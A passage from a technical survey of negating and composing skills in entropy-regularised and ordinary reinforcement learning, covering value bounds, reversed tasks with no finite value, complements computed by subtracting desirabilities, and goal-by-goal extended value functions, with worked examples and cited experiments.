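| Any-estimate bounds with −Q, as τ goes to 0 | −0.97 | 96.06 |
| Version for ordinary reinforcement learning | −97.03 | 96.06 |
| Largest and smallest reward only | −99.00 | 0.00 |

The last row does not use the skill. It assumes that the agent receives the best or worst reward at every step after the first, and it gives the tightest upper bound in the table. The best practical combination therefore takes the lower bound from the skill and the upper bound from the rewards, which places the value between −0.97 and 0. More generally, if the original rewards are never negative, Q_reversed lies between −Q and 0. This range is narrow when the skill earns a single reward at the end of a run and wide when it earns rewards continually.

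Even with a narrow range, the agent may not be able to choose a move. The same calculation puts the value of the robot's other move from the hall, to the garden, between −0.96 and 0. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so they can't show which move is better.

The minimum and maximum over all states are also hard to find in a large problem. In *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues (2024) replace them with the extremes over a batch of recorded experience. They prove that, for sufficiently smooth value functions, the bounds still hold with high probability after adding a small margin. The number of samples this guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the states and actions. If the actions are continuous, the agent must also sample actions to estimate each soft maximum, and the required number grows roughly as exp(2/(τ(1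 − γ))). At γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1 this is e²⁰⁰⁰, which is too many to draw in practice, although small samples may still give usable estimates.

### The error as another task

These bounds all follow from an exact result in the earlier paper by Adamczyk and colleagues on reward shaping and composition. They prove that the error left by applying f to the value function is itself an optimal soft value function. For negation,

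Q_reversed(s, a) = −Q(s, a) + K(s, a)

K(s, a) = r_C(s, a) + γE[τ log E[exp(K(s′, a′)/τ)]], with a′ drawn from the negated policy

K belongs to an entropy-regularised task with reward r_C, in which the negated policy replaces the reference policy. In a deterministic, undiscounted problem, K(s, a) is the gap at the next state. Hunt and colleagues' correction for averages is another special case.

Since r_C is never negative, neither is K, which gives the lower bound. Replacing the soft maximum in the equation with an ordinary maximum gives C and removes the penalty for departing from the negated policy. In the robot example, the negated policy parks in the garage. An agent that drives out to the kitchen so it can come back and collect the spread again incurs the penalty, which exactly cancels what the round trip adds as τ goes to 0. K therefore counts the garage once and comes to 0.99, the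 true error. Without the penalty, C counts the garage on every visit.

An agent can learn K with the same algorithms as any other soft value function. It can do so offline, from the data it collected for the original skill, because r_C depends only on the skill's values and the observed transitions. However, it could also use that data to learn the reversed task directly, by changing the sign of each recorded reward. With exact updates, learning K from an initial value of zero produces the same sequence of estimates as learning Q_reversed from an initial value of −Q, so whether the correction saves any training depends on how good a starting point −Q is.

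### What the experiments tested

Adamczyk and colleagues tested the learned correction on a small maze, using the minimum of two tasks' rewards, with γ = 0.98 and τ = 0.5. They compared how quickly K and the directly learned composite value function converged, averaged over 25 random initialisations, and report that composition made learning faster.

The main experiment in the paper on compositional bounds used "or". In a deterministic grid of 6 by 6 cells, one base task rewarded the agent for reaching cells on the left side and the other for reaching cells along the bottom. Reaching a rewarding cell did not end the episode, but one penalised cell did. A network then trained for 100,000 steps on the composite task, whose reward was the larger of the two. Adamczyk and colleagues used the larger of the two skills' Q values as a lower bound on the new values and compared several ways of enforcing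 it, with 50 trials for each:

- Hard clipping raises any training target that falls below the bound.
- Soft clipping adds a penalty to the training loss for each violation.
- Test clipping applies the bound only when the agent chooses an action.

Soft clipping eliminated violations of the bound fastest. Fewer violations generally went with higher reward, except with test clipping. Agents using it earned high rewards even though their networks' values stayed inaccurate, because either base skill already solves the composite task.

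The other tests in that paper used small grids that the researchers could solve exactly. In some, including the experiment on how common rewards were, they composed tasks by averaging them. In another, they varied how reliably an action had its intended effect. The bound was closer to the true value function when the dynamics were nearly deterministic. The composed policy was closest to the optimal one when the dynamics were very noisy, but only because the agent then had too little influence for either policy to move far from the reference policy.

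In their experiments, the two papers on any-estimate bounds computed bounds at each training step from the network's or table's current values, not from a reused skill, and clipped the new values to fit. In the 2024 paper, Adamczyk and colleagues found that clipping sped up learning in randomly generated 7-by-7 mazes where a move went in the intended direction 75% of the time. The speedup was largest when the agent knew the dynamics and rewards. On standard control problems with neural networks, they found signs of faster training but concluded that the method needed further changes. They also found that when the initial values were far from zero, the bounds were too loose to clip anything. Bounds computed from a negated skill could also be too loose wherever its values are far from those of the reversed task.

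None of these experiments tested negation. The papers prove that −Q is a lower bound, but they do not measure how far it falls below the true values, how large C and D are for a negated skill, or how well an agent performs when it acts on one. The results for "or" are a poor guide to negation, because each base skill in that experiment was already a good policy for the new task, whereas a skill for reaching B is usually a bad policy for avoiding it.

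## When the reversed task has no finite solution

The bounds on the reversed task assume a discount factor below 1, which keeps every total finite. Without discounting, the reversed task may have no finite value, usually because of a small penalty per step.

Many base skills have such a cost because it teaches the agent to finish quickly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a reward of −0.1 for every step in their four-room building and 2 at the goal. Todorov's arm model uses a constant running cost to penalise duration. Negating the whole reward turns this cost into a positive reward for every step before the agent finishes.

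*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or learned rewards, includes two tasks that are exact reversals of each other. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or end the episode early by moving to a terminal state. Every reward is −1 in the first task and +1 in the second, so the best plan is to leave at once in the first and never leave in the second. The time limit keeps both totals finite, but many base skills have no such limit.

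### A single state with an exit

The smallest example has one state and an exit. By default, the agent stays with probability 0.9 and leaves with probability 0.1. Each step costs c, including the one on which the agent leaves, and the exit has a reward of 0. With τ = 1 and no discounting, the linear equation for the desirability of the state is

z = exp(−c) (0.9z + 0.1)

which gives

z = 0.1 exp(−c) / (1 − 0.9 exp(−c))

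Reversal replaces −c with c throughout. The table gives the value (log z) and the average number of steps the optimal agent takes before leaving. The average is 10 under the default behaviour.

| Step cost c | Original value | Original steps | Reversed value | Reversed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.41 | 6.9 | 0.67 | 19 |
| 0.1 | −0.72 | 5.4 | 3.03 | 187 |
| 0.105 | −0.75 | 5.3 | 5.73 | 2,774 |
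| 0.11 | −0.77 | 5.2 | Infinite | No limit |

At c = 0.1, negating the skill gives an estimate of 0.72 for the value of the reversed task, but the true value is 3.03. At c = 0.11, the estimate rises only to 0.77, while the true value becomes infinite. Nothing in the original value function indicates this change.

The limit comes from the KL penalty. If the default policy leaves one time in ten, an agent that always stays incurs a penalty of log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 per step. With a reward of 0.1 for staying, staying forever loses about 0.005 per step, so the agent should leave eventually. With a reward of 0.11, it gains about 0.005 per step, and the total grows without limit.

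A program that solves the equation may not detect that there is no finite solution. Solving it directly at c = 0.11 gives z = −24, which has no real logarithm and so corresponds to no value. Repeated updates from a starting value of 0 are more misleading. After 100 updates, the estimates are 2.2 for c = 0.1 and 2.8 for c = 0.11, and both are still rising slowly. The difference becomes obvious only after many more updates. After 10,000, the estimates are 3.03 and 49.6.

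### The condition for larger problems

With more than one state, the matrix M replaces the factor 0.9 exp(−c). Whether the equation has a positive solution depends on the spectral radius of M, the factor by which each multiplication by M eventually scales a vector. Todorov requires the cost q(x) of each state to be non-negative, so every factor exp(−q(x)) in M is at most 1 and no row sums to more than 1. As long as the passive dynamics eventually reach a terminal state, the spectral radius is below 1 and the equation has a positive solution. Reversal replaces exp(−q) with exp(q), which can raise the spectral radius to 1 or above.

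If every step has the same cost c, the condition for a finite reversed value is

c < τ log(1/ρ)

where ρ is the long-run probability that a default run which has not yet ended will continue for another step. For the household robot, with its uniform reference policy, ρ is about 0.906. Its moves cost 0.1, so without discounting its kitchen skill has a finite reversal only at temperatures above about 1.02. At τ = 0.5, the temperature used earlier to compose "or", the reversed task has no finite value. Never parking incurs a KL penalty of about 0.05 per move, and each move earns 0.1. The earlier examples of reversal without discounting avoided the problem because their moves had no cost.

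In a large world, ρ is usually close to 1, so the upper limit on c is roughly τ divided by the number of steps the default behaviour still needs to finish. If the default needs 200 more steps and τ = 1, the step cost can be at most about 0.005.

A finite solution may not exist even if every possible policy, including the default behaviour, is certain to finish. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, show this with an agent that has two actions, each of which reaches the goal half the time. The first gives a reward of −1 per attempt and the second gives −2. The agent is strongly averse to risk, and its utility for a total reward w is −(1/2)ʷ. With the first action, a run of t attempts has probability 1/2ᵗ and utility −2ᵗ, so each possible length adds −1 to the expected utility, and the sum is minus infinity. The second action also gives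 minus infinity, so the agent can't tell the actions apart by comparing these values, although the first gives more reward for any number of attempts. For a fixed policy, Liu and Koenig prove that the contribution of runs up to their final phase is finite exactly when the powers of the corresponding matrix shrink to zero, which is the same condition as the one on M.

Reversing a published example of a soft value function gives the same sum. *Will it Blend?* (Van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) describes a state with two actions, "left", which stays put, and "right", which ends the run. Both give a reward of −1, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The reversed task has a finite value only if exp(1/τ)/2 is below 1, so τ must exceed about 1.44. At that threshold, each run length contributes 1 to the desirability, as in Liu and Koenig's example with the sign changed. At τ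 = 2, the original value is −1.66 and the reversed value is 3.09.

The link with risk aversion is exact for linearly solvable problems. The value of the reversed task is the α = 2 solution in the family that Dvijotham and Todorov describe, with the original skill's costs. For problems that run until they reach a terminal state, their existence theorem covers non-negative costs with α up to 1, so it does not cover the reversal.

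Reversal is most likely to fail for a skill that finishes quickly. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) approximates the shortest-path problem by giving every step a constant cost and then scaling the cost up. A larger cost brings the agent closer to the shortest path, but a large enough cost leaves the reversed task with no finite solution. Lowering the temperature has the same effect. In the limit of ordinary reinforcement learning there is no KL penalty, and any positive reward per step makes the reversed value infinite if the agent can avoid finishing.

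### The assumption that reversal breaks

Exact "or" composition requires two conditions, which van Niekerk and colleagues assume. Any policy that might never finish must have a value unbounded below, and the optimal value must be bounded above. A step cost normally ensures both. An agent that never finishes then loses without limit, and the KL penalty can only add to the loss.

After reversal, the payment raises the value of staying and the penalty lowers it. In the one-state example with c = 0.1, the penalty is larger, so staying forever still has a value of minus infinity and the assumption about unfinished runs holds. With c = 0.11, staying forever has a value of plus infinity, so both the assumption and the upper bound on the optimal value fail. The agent therefore can't add the reversed skill to its library and combine it with others as before.

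An infinite value also hides the part of the reward that the designer cared about. Suppose the reversed task rewards the household robot for continuing to move and penalises parking in the kitchen by 1. At low temperature, driving forever between the hall and the kitchen has an infinite total, and so does driving forever between the garden and the gate. Raising the parking penalty from 1 to 1,000 would change neither total.

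### Discounts, deadlines and averages

The usual remedy is a discount factor below 1. The bounds of Adamczyk and colleagues rely on such a discount and cover reversed tasks that reward the agent for delaying. The next table shows the one-state example at c = 0.11, with the discount applied in the soft Bellman equation.

| Discount factor | Reversed value | Average steps before leaving |
|---|---|---|
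| 0.9 | 0.65 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 66 |
| 0.999 | 5.23 | 1,680 |
| 1 | Infinite | No limit |

The values are finite, but the agent still delays ending the episode. With a reward of 0.2 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, it stays for about 106,000 steps on average. A lower discount factor shortens the delay but also makes distant endings matter less. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for only 35% of its value.

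A deadline also makes the total finite and, unlike a discount, keeps the equation linear. Dvijotham and Todorov note that problems with a fixed number of steps always have a solution. In the one-state example, the value after 100 of the updates described above is the value with a deadline of 100 steps. At c = 0.11, this value is 2.8, and it rises to 7.8 with a deadline of 1,000 steps. The agent is still rewarded for using up the time, and its best action now depends on how much time is left.

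Another option is to maximise the average reward per step. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) combines this objective with entropy regularisation for tasks that continue indefinitely, where the total reward is unbounded. *EVAL* (2025) also presents it as an alternative to discounting. In a linearly solvable problem, the principal eigenvalue of a matrix determines the average, and Dvijotham and Todorov prove that a solution exists if the passive dynamics can lead from every state to every other. That condition rules out terminal states. The objective is still well defined if the average is extended to runs that can end, with a reward of zero afterwards, but a one-off reward for finishing then adds nothing to the average. At c = 0.11, the best plan is then to stay forever for a net gain of about 0.005 per step.

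A one-off bonus for leaving does not solve the problem in an undiscounted reversed task. In the one-state example, an exit reward of b multiplies z by exp(b) but leaves the denominator, 1 − 0.9 exp(c), unchanged, so no finite bonus can make up for a reward that the agent can keep collecting forever. A similar problem arises in imitation learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how rewards that are always positive encourage agents to prolong an episode, while rewards that are always negative encourage them to end it early. The terminal state implicitly has a reward of zero in both cases, and one remedy there is to learn a reward for it explicitly.

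### Reversing only the ending

The designer can instead keep the step cost and reverse only the terminal rewards. M then stays the same, so if the original task had a finite solution, the new one does too. But this is a different task from reversing the whole reward. In the one-state example the exit reward is 0, so reversing it changes nothing. At c = 0.1 the value is still −0.72 and the agent still leaves after about five steps, whereas reversing the whole reward makes it stay for 187 steps.

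The result also depends on which endings are available. In van Niekerk and colleagues' video game, only collecting a blue object ends an episode of the blue task. Reversing only the terminal reward, so that the agent avoids blue objects, makes collecting one worth −1. But with no discounting and zero temperature, an agent that never collects one loses 0.1 per step forever, so its best plan is to go straight to the nearest blue object, exactly as in the original task.

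If other objects could also end the episode, with a reward of 0, the agent would normally go to one of them, but it would go to the blue object if the nearest alternative were more than ten steps further away. This limit depends on the step cost.

The table compares the possible choices for the household robot at τ = 0.5 without discounting, starting in the hall.

| Part of the reward reversed | Each move | Park in kitchen | Park in garage | Value | Runs that end in the kitchen |
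|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 95% |
| Terminal rewards | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | −1.02 | 24% |
| Step cost | +0.1 | 1 | 0 | Infinite | No optimal finishing policy |
| Both | +0.1 | −1 | 0 | Infinite | No optimal finishing policy |

The complement swaps the terminal rewards, which gives the same behaviour as the second row because it adds 1 to that row's reward for each ending.

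The designer therefore has to decide which part of the reward "not" applies to. If the step cost stands for time or electricity, it should keep its sign, since the robot uses electricity when driving whatever its task. If it stands for something the new task is meant to encourage, such as time spent in a room, it should change sign, and the designer then needs a deadline, a discount or a high enough temperature to keep the value finite. The designer can't make this choice using the learned Q function, because it stores running and terminal rewards as a single number, and negating it changes the sign of both.

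## Computing a complement by subtraction

The complement of a skill keeps the step cost and swaps the good and bad endings. In a linearly solvable problem, we can compute it by subtracting desirabilities. Negating the value function does not produce it. The subtraction is exact when there are only two kinds of ending. It requires one learned function besides the skill, and at low temperatures tiny errors in either function can make the result useless.

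### Sorting runs by their endings

Suppose every terminal state gives either a high reward h or a low reward l, and write a = exp(h/τ) and b = exp(l/τ) for the two desirabilities. A terminal state with desirability z in the base skill must have desirability a + b − z in the complement, which swaps a and b.

The number a + b is the same at every exit. It is therefore a multiple of the terminal desirabilities of a very simple task, in which every exit has reward 0 and so desirability 1. Call this the bounding task and its solution z₁. The linear Bellman equation carries weighted sums from the exits to every other state, as it does for "or", so the complement of a skill z_B is

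z_C(x) = (a + b) z₁(x) − z_B(x) at every state x

The path formula shows why two functions are enough. Each default run contributes to the desirability of the state where it starts. Let P be the total contribution, before any terminal reward, of runs that end at good exits, and let N be the total for all other runs. Then

z₁ = P + N

z_B = aP + bN

z_C = bP + aN

The first two equations determine P and N, which give the third. The skill gives only one equation in two unknowns, so no formula that uses only z_B can work.

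For the undiscounted household robot with τ = 0.5 and parking rewards of 1 and 0, a + b is 8.39. The table shows how to compute the complement of "park in the kitchen".

| Place | z₁ | (a + b) z₁ | Kitchen skill | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.334 | 2.80 | 1.83 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen | 0.584 | 4.90 | 3.38 | 1.52 |
| Garage | 0.584 | 4.90 | 1.52 | 3.38 |
| Garden | 0.231 | 1.94 | 1.10 | 0.84 |

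The last column matches the garage skill, as expected in a house with two parking places. In a house with ten, the same two functions would give "park in any of the other nine" without the robot having to learn nine skills first.

The subtraction also solves the reversed task when moves have no cost, because the complement and the reversed task then differ only by the constant h + l. At the junction with exits worth 1 and 0, the complement's value is 0.620 at τ = 1. Subtracting h + l = 1 gives −0.380, which is the true value of the reversed task, whereas −V gave −0.620.

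The controller for the complement is no longer a mixture of the component controllers, because one of its proportions is negative. In the hall, the bounding task's controller moves to the kitchen 71.6% of the time and the kitchen skill's controller 75.5% of the time. With proportions of 2.89 and −1.89, the complement's controller moves there 64% of the time. This is lower than either component's figure, so the robot could not produce the behaviour by picking one of the two controllers at random. It has to compute z_C first and derive its moves from that.

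### Conditions

The subtraction depends on several things:

- The agent must have solved the bounding task. This costs about as much as one more skill, but a single solution serves every skill in the library.
- The skill and the bounding task must share their reference policy, temperature, running rewards and terminal states, with no discounting.
- The terminal rewards must take only two values, both finite.
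- The composition rule must accept a negative weight.

Published theorems differ on whether subtraction is allowed. Van Niekerk and colleagues rule it out by requiring non-negative weights, while Todorov requires only that the weighted sum be positive at every exit. He calls components that are zero or negative in places generalised desirability functions, because they don't solve a well-defined control problem of their own. Subtracting a skill is the same as adding a component that is negative everywhere, so his theorem allows it if the sum stays positive. With two-valued rewards it always does, because a + b − z is either a or b.

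The linear step in the proof by van Niekerk and colleagues works for weights of either sign, so the subtraction extends to entropy-regularised agents in deterministic worlds, with action desirabilities Z(s, a) in place of z(x). It does not extend to such agents in stochastic worlds, because their equation is not linear.

### Rewards in between

With graded rewards, the subtraction solves a slightly different task. An exit with reward r should have reward h + l − r in the complement, which corresponds to a desirability of ab/z. Because z lies between b and a, the product (a − z)(z − b) is never negative. Dividing it by z and rearranging gives

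a + b − z ≥ ab/z

so the subtraction never understates an exit's value. The ratio of the left side to the right is largest when z is halfway between a and b, where it equals (a + b)²/(4ab), or cosh²(R/2τ), with R = h − l. The desirability of every other state is a sum of terminal desirabilities with non-negative weights, so the same limit on the ratio holds there too. In terms of value, the subtraction overstates the true complement by at most

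2τ log cosh(R/2τ)

This is also the upper limit on the reversal gap. For R = 1, this limit is 0.24 at τ = 1 and 0.86 at τ = 0.1.

An error of this kind can undo most of the benefit. In the earlier example, an agent could go left to the junction or right to an exit D with a reward of 0.4. In the complement, D should be worth 0.6, but at τ = 1 the subtraction gives 0.80. The value of going left, 0.620, is still exact. The agent then goes left 45.5% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the optimal policy and 44.5% for the negated one. At τ = 0.1 it goes left 33% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the optimal policy.

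The two kinds of reward also give "not" different meanings. *A Task Algebra For Agents In Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, 2020) illustrates this with a grid where the agent can stop anywhere and the task is to go to the left wall. The complement is "go to the right wall" if the reward falls gradually with distance from the left wall, and "stop anywhere except the left wall" if the reward has only two values. Applying the subtraction to graded rewards at a low temperature gives something close to the second meaning. The next table shows this for five columns of cells at τ = 0.1.

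| Column | Reward for "go left" | True complement | Result of subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left wall) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 (right wall) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A designer who only wanted the agent to avoid the left wall might prefer the last column, but it would be a poor substitute for "go right" because the agent would value being one cell from the left wall nearly as much as being at the opposite side.

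Only two-valued rewards obey all the laws of logic. With them, no goal satisfies a contradiction such as "left and not left, and bottom and not bottom". Nangue Tasse points out that with graded rewards the same expression still describes a meaningful task, going to the centre.

### How small errors grow

Suppose the rewards meet every condition but the agent has learned V_B only approximately. The two numbers being subtracted may be almost equal, and their difference may be smaller than the error in either.

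Let Δ be the amount by which the value of the skill exceeds the value of its complement in some state. The skill's desirability is then exp(Δ/τ) times the complement's. An error of ε in V_B changes z_B by a fraction of about ε/τ, so the relative error in z_C is about

(ε/τ) exp(Δ/τ)

For a gap of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, the skill's desirability is 148 times that of the complement. An error of 0.001 in V_B changes z_B by about 1%, which is about 1.5 times z_C. If the agent has overestimated V_B by this amount, the subtraction gives a negative number, which has no logarithm, so the complement's value is undefined there. If the agent has underestimated V_B by the same amount, the computed z_C is about 2.5 times its true value, and the complement's value is about 0.09 too high.

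The table shows the same calculation at other temperatures, with the gap still at 0.5. The last column gives the largest overestimate of V_B that keeps the result positive.

| Temperature τ | z_B divided by z_C | Relative error in z_C from an error of 0.001 | Largest tolerable overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 44,500% | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 149% | 0.0007 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 6% | 0.016 |
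| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.5% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.2% | 0.47 |

At low temperatures, the gap is roughly the extra cost of reaching an alternative exit instead of B. With a step cost of 0.1, the gap is 0.5 where the nearest alternative is about five steps further away than B. The subtraction is therefore most reliable where the alternatives are nearer than B, and least reliable close to B, where an agent that must end up elsewhere most needs good values. In the robot's kitchen, the garage is only one move away, so the gap is small.

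Errors in the bounding task have a similar effect. If both functions were too high by the same amount, the errors would cancel and z_C would be off by only that amount, but there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to have matching errors.

The complement's terminal rewards lie between l and h, so its value in any state must lie between V₁ + l and V₁ + h, where V₁ is the value of the bounding task. When the subtraction gives a negative result, an agent can avoid an undefined value by using the lower bound, V₁ + l, instead. This estimate is inaccurate, and in the example above, with rewards of 1 and 0, it would be about 0.5 too low.

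### Undefined regions in an experiment

Todorov encountered the positivity problem while studying how few components can represent a whole family of tasks. The state was a point in a disk containing an L-shaped obstacle. The passive dynamics pushed the point around the disk, each moment inside had a small constant cost, and the task was to leave through a chosen part of the edge. The discretised problem had 24,520 interior states and 4,163 boundary states.

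The exact solution multiplies the list of terminal desirabilities by a matrix. Todorov replaced this matrix with a simpler one built from its singular value decomposition, which finds the patterns that best reproduce a matrix in the least-squares sense. He computed the patterns from 200 versions of the task, with exits evenly spaced around the edge, then compared the approximate solution for one exit with the exact solution.

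The approximate desirability was close to the exact one with both 70 and 40 components, and Todorov reports that it looked perfect with far fewer. The value function was harder to approximate. The components take both positive and negative values, so their weighted sum was zero or negative in some regions, all near the boundary, and the value there was undefined.

The terminal costs help explain the contrast. They ranged from 0 at the desired exit to about 13 on the far side, so the terminal desirabilities ranged from 1 to about 0.000002. A least-squares fit weights an error of 0.001 equally everywhere, but that error is negligible at the desired exit and about 500 times the true value on the far side. Todorov also observed that the components for the smaller singular values varied only near the boundary, so omitting them does the most damage there.

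Todorov's result shows that a signed combination can approximate z well and still leave the value undefined in some regions. It did not test negation, since none of the components was a learned skill and he did not compute a complement. He suggests using only positive components in the decomposition, which he had tried only in preliminary work. That would remove the undefined regions, but a complement computed by subtraction always has a negative term.

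### What the maximum hides

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the subtraction loses its information altogether. Let V_U be the value when every exit gives the high reward. At zero temperature in a deterministic world,

V_U = max(V_B, V_C)

because the best exit overall is a good one either for the skill or for its complement. If V_U is larger than V_B, the agent can conclude that V_C = V_U. If the two are equal, it learns only that V_C is no larger than V_B and no more than R below it.

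Suppose that B is one move away, each move subtracts 0.1 from the return, and the rewards are 1 and 0. V_B and V_U, the two functions that the agent has stored, are then both 0.9, whether the nearest alternative exit is five or eight moves away. But the complement is worth 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. As τ goes to 0, the "or" formula becomes a plain maximum, but the formula with a negative weight has no such limit in states where B is the best exit, because it subtracts two quantities that have become indistinguishable.

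At positive temperatures, the losing exits still contribute slightly to the soft value. With a gap of 0.4 at τ = 0.05, they add about 0.00002. Double-precision numbers hold about 16 digits, so once the gap exceeds roughly 37 times the temperature, rounding removes the contribution even if the agent has learned perfectly.

Keeping the exits separate avoids the problem. In linearly solvable problems, the terminal representation of Esterhuysen and Jonsson stores one function for each exit. The agent can then build the complement as a sum with only positive weights, so no cancellation occurs. Graded rewards are no harder to handle than two-valued ones. This requires storing one function per exit instead of two in total.

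### A value for every goal

Nangue Tasse and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their agent learns an extended value function Q̄(s, g, a), the value of taking action a in state s when the agent must finish at goal g. Finishing anywhere else incurs a penalty at least as large as the range of rewards times the diameter of the world (the number of steps between the two states furthest apart). The agent then always goes to g if it can, even when the task gives g a low reward.

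Because the penalty forces the agent to g in every task, its best route there is the same in every task. For deterministic dynamics, no discounting and rewards that differ only at the goals, the extended value splits into two parts:

Q̄(s, g, a) = G(s, g, a) + r(g)

G is the total running reward along the route and r(g) is the terminal reward. Changing the task changes only r(g). The complement is therefore

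Q̄_C = Q̄_U + Q̄_∅ − Q̄

where Q̄_U belongs to the universal task, in which every goal gives the highest reward, and Q̄_∅ belongs to the empty task, in which every goal gives the lowest. G appears twice with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves G + highest + lowest − r(g), exactly as required. The formula has the same shape as the subtraction of desirabilities, where (a + b)z₁ is the sum of the universal and empty solutions. But here it applies to the values themselves, so no exponential magnifies the errors. If each of the three functions is within 0.001 of the truth, the result is within 0.003.

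The agent must subtract for each goal separately before picking the best goal. The table gives the undiscounted, zero-temperature values of the robot's move from the hall to the kitchen.

| Function | Ending in the kitchen | Ending in the garage | Best goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal task | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Empty task | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Kitchen skill | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Complement | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

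The correct value of the complement is 0.8. Subtracting the ordinary values in the last column would give 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.1.

The theorem also covers graded terminal rewards, because the proof does not depend on how many different rewards there are. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues composed "neither" from the two base tasks in the four-room building, the agent went to the bottom-right room, which neither task had rewarded. It could do so because it had also learned how to reach unrewarded rooms.

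To learn this, the agent records each terminal state it discovers and, after every step, updates its values for all the goals found so far. Learning an extended function took more samples than learning an ordinary one, by a constant factor, and the table of values is larger by a factor equal to the number of goals. However, the agent needs fewer base tasks. In a version of the building with 40 goals, it needed seven, compared with 40 for a method that has only "or".

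### Two tasks determine all the others

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that even seven is more than necessary. With two-valued rewards, the part of an extended value function that concerns a particular goal, which they call a slice, can take only two forms. If the goal is desirable in the task, the slice is the same as in the universal task. Otherwise, it is the same as in the empty task. An agent that has learned the extended value functions for these two tasks can assemble the solution to any other task by choosing a slice for each goal. Earlier work described this pattern but did not develop its consequences.

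Negation then requires no arithmetic. To complement a task, the agent takes the universal slice for every goal that was undesired in the original task and the empty slice for every goal that was desired. Any two tasks would also work if every goal is desired in exactly one of them, so a skill and its separately learned complement are enough to solve every task in the family. The split into G and r(g) implies that the universal and empty slices differ only by the constant h − l for any goal the agent can reach, so even a single extended function would be enough if its values were exact.

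Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared slice selection with the original method, which also learns base tasks and combines them with minimum, maximum and subtraction. In buildings with 4, 8 and 16 goals, the two methods achieved the same returns once training had converged. Before convergence, slice selection achieved higher returns for the same amount of training per function. In the video game with coloured shapes, the original method needed fewer training steps per function, but it had more functions to train and so took longer overall to reach good performance.

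### Slipping

Both versions of goal-by-goal composition assume that actions have deterministic outcomes. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which outcomes are random. It has one action for every set of goals, and each action leads to a random member of its set. The action for a set of k goals carries a penalty of 0.5/k², so smaller sets have larger penalties. Reaching a desired goal gives a reward of 1, and reaching any other goal gives 0.

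Suppose there are three goals and the task is "not the first". The best action leads to the second or third goal at random. It has a cost of 0.125 and never fails, so it is worth 0.875. An agent that composes goal by goal does not choose this action, because for the second goal alone it misses half the time and incurs the penalty for finishing elsewhere. The agent prefers the action that leads only to the second goal, which is worth 0.5. In general, with n goals, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of desired goals has its own best action, so no small collection of stored policies covers them all. Subtracting desirabilities avoids this difficulty with noise in a linearly solvable problem, where the agent can reshape the noise at a cost.

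How much this matters in practice depends on the amount of noise. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested composition in the four-room building with an agent that sometimes slipped in a random direction, using graded rewards and terminal states that differed between tasks. They report that composition could still produce policies that were optimal or very close to it.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof ran a larger version of this test, with slip probabilities up to 0.5 and up to 682 tasks per building. They retrained the value functions at each slip probability. Both methods stayed close to the optimum when slips were rare and fell below it when slips were common, but the original method fell further. The difference grew with the share of negated terms in the task's logical expression. The table shows the extra return from selecting slices, measured in the building with 16 goals, where reaching a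 desired goal is worth 2.

| Share of terms negated | Observations | No slipping | Slip probability 0.2 | Slip probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 20–40% | 146 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 40–60% | 1,497 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 60–80% | 184 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.34 |
| 80–100% | 7 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 2.34 |

The first and last rows are based on very few observations, but the three in between show the same trend. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that errors in the learned values cause this trend. A minimum or maximum returns one of its inputs, while a subtraction produces a new value that combines the errors of three functions. The explanation fits the data, though they did not test it separately. In the video game, slipping affected both methods equally, but only one of the five tasks there used negation, and only once.

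### Half-trained skills

Errors also arise when training stops early. In *Learning Operators with NEAT for Boolean Composition in Reinforcement Learning*, Esterhuysen (2025) tested the goal-by-goal subtraction on value functions at various stages of training and compared it with a small neural network that took the same three numbers and returned a value for the complement. An evolutionary algorithm selected networks by how well agents performed with them.

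In a four-room building with four goals, the evolved networks earned more reward than the subtraction at most levels of training, and by wider margins than for "and". The subtraction did as well once training was complete. The networks kept their advantage in a larger building with 12 goals and half-trained skills, but in the video game the advantage was not statistically significant for negation. Esterhuysen notes that the evolved networks are less predictable than the fixed rule and that the worst of them were not competitive. Producing them takes many trial runs on composed tasks, so the method loses some of the appeal of composing skills without further training.

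One of these experiments shows a limit that better training would not remove. Esterhuysen gave agents a reward of 0.1 for a desired goal, −0.15 for any other goal and −0.1 for each step. Even with fully trained skills, agents that used the subtraction often failed to reach a desired goal of the negated task. The rewards can explain such failures. An agent standing on an undesired goal loses 0.15 by stopping there, but would lose 0.2 in total by walking three steps to a desired one. Stopping is then the optimal solution to the complement, even though the negation was meant to exclude that outcome.

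## Combining one skill with the negation of another

People rarely ask a robot only to avoid something. The usual request is "do A but not B", such as "stack the blocks but don't hit the tower". An agent that has skills for A and B could treat this as an average in which B counts negatively. The new task then has the reward (r_A − r_B)/2, and the tempting estimate of its optimal Q function is

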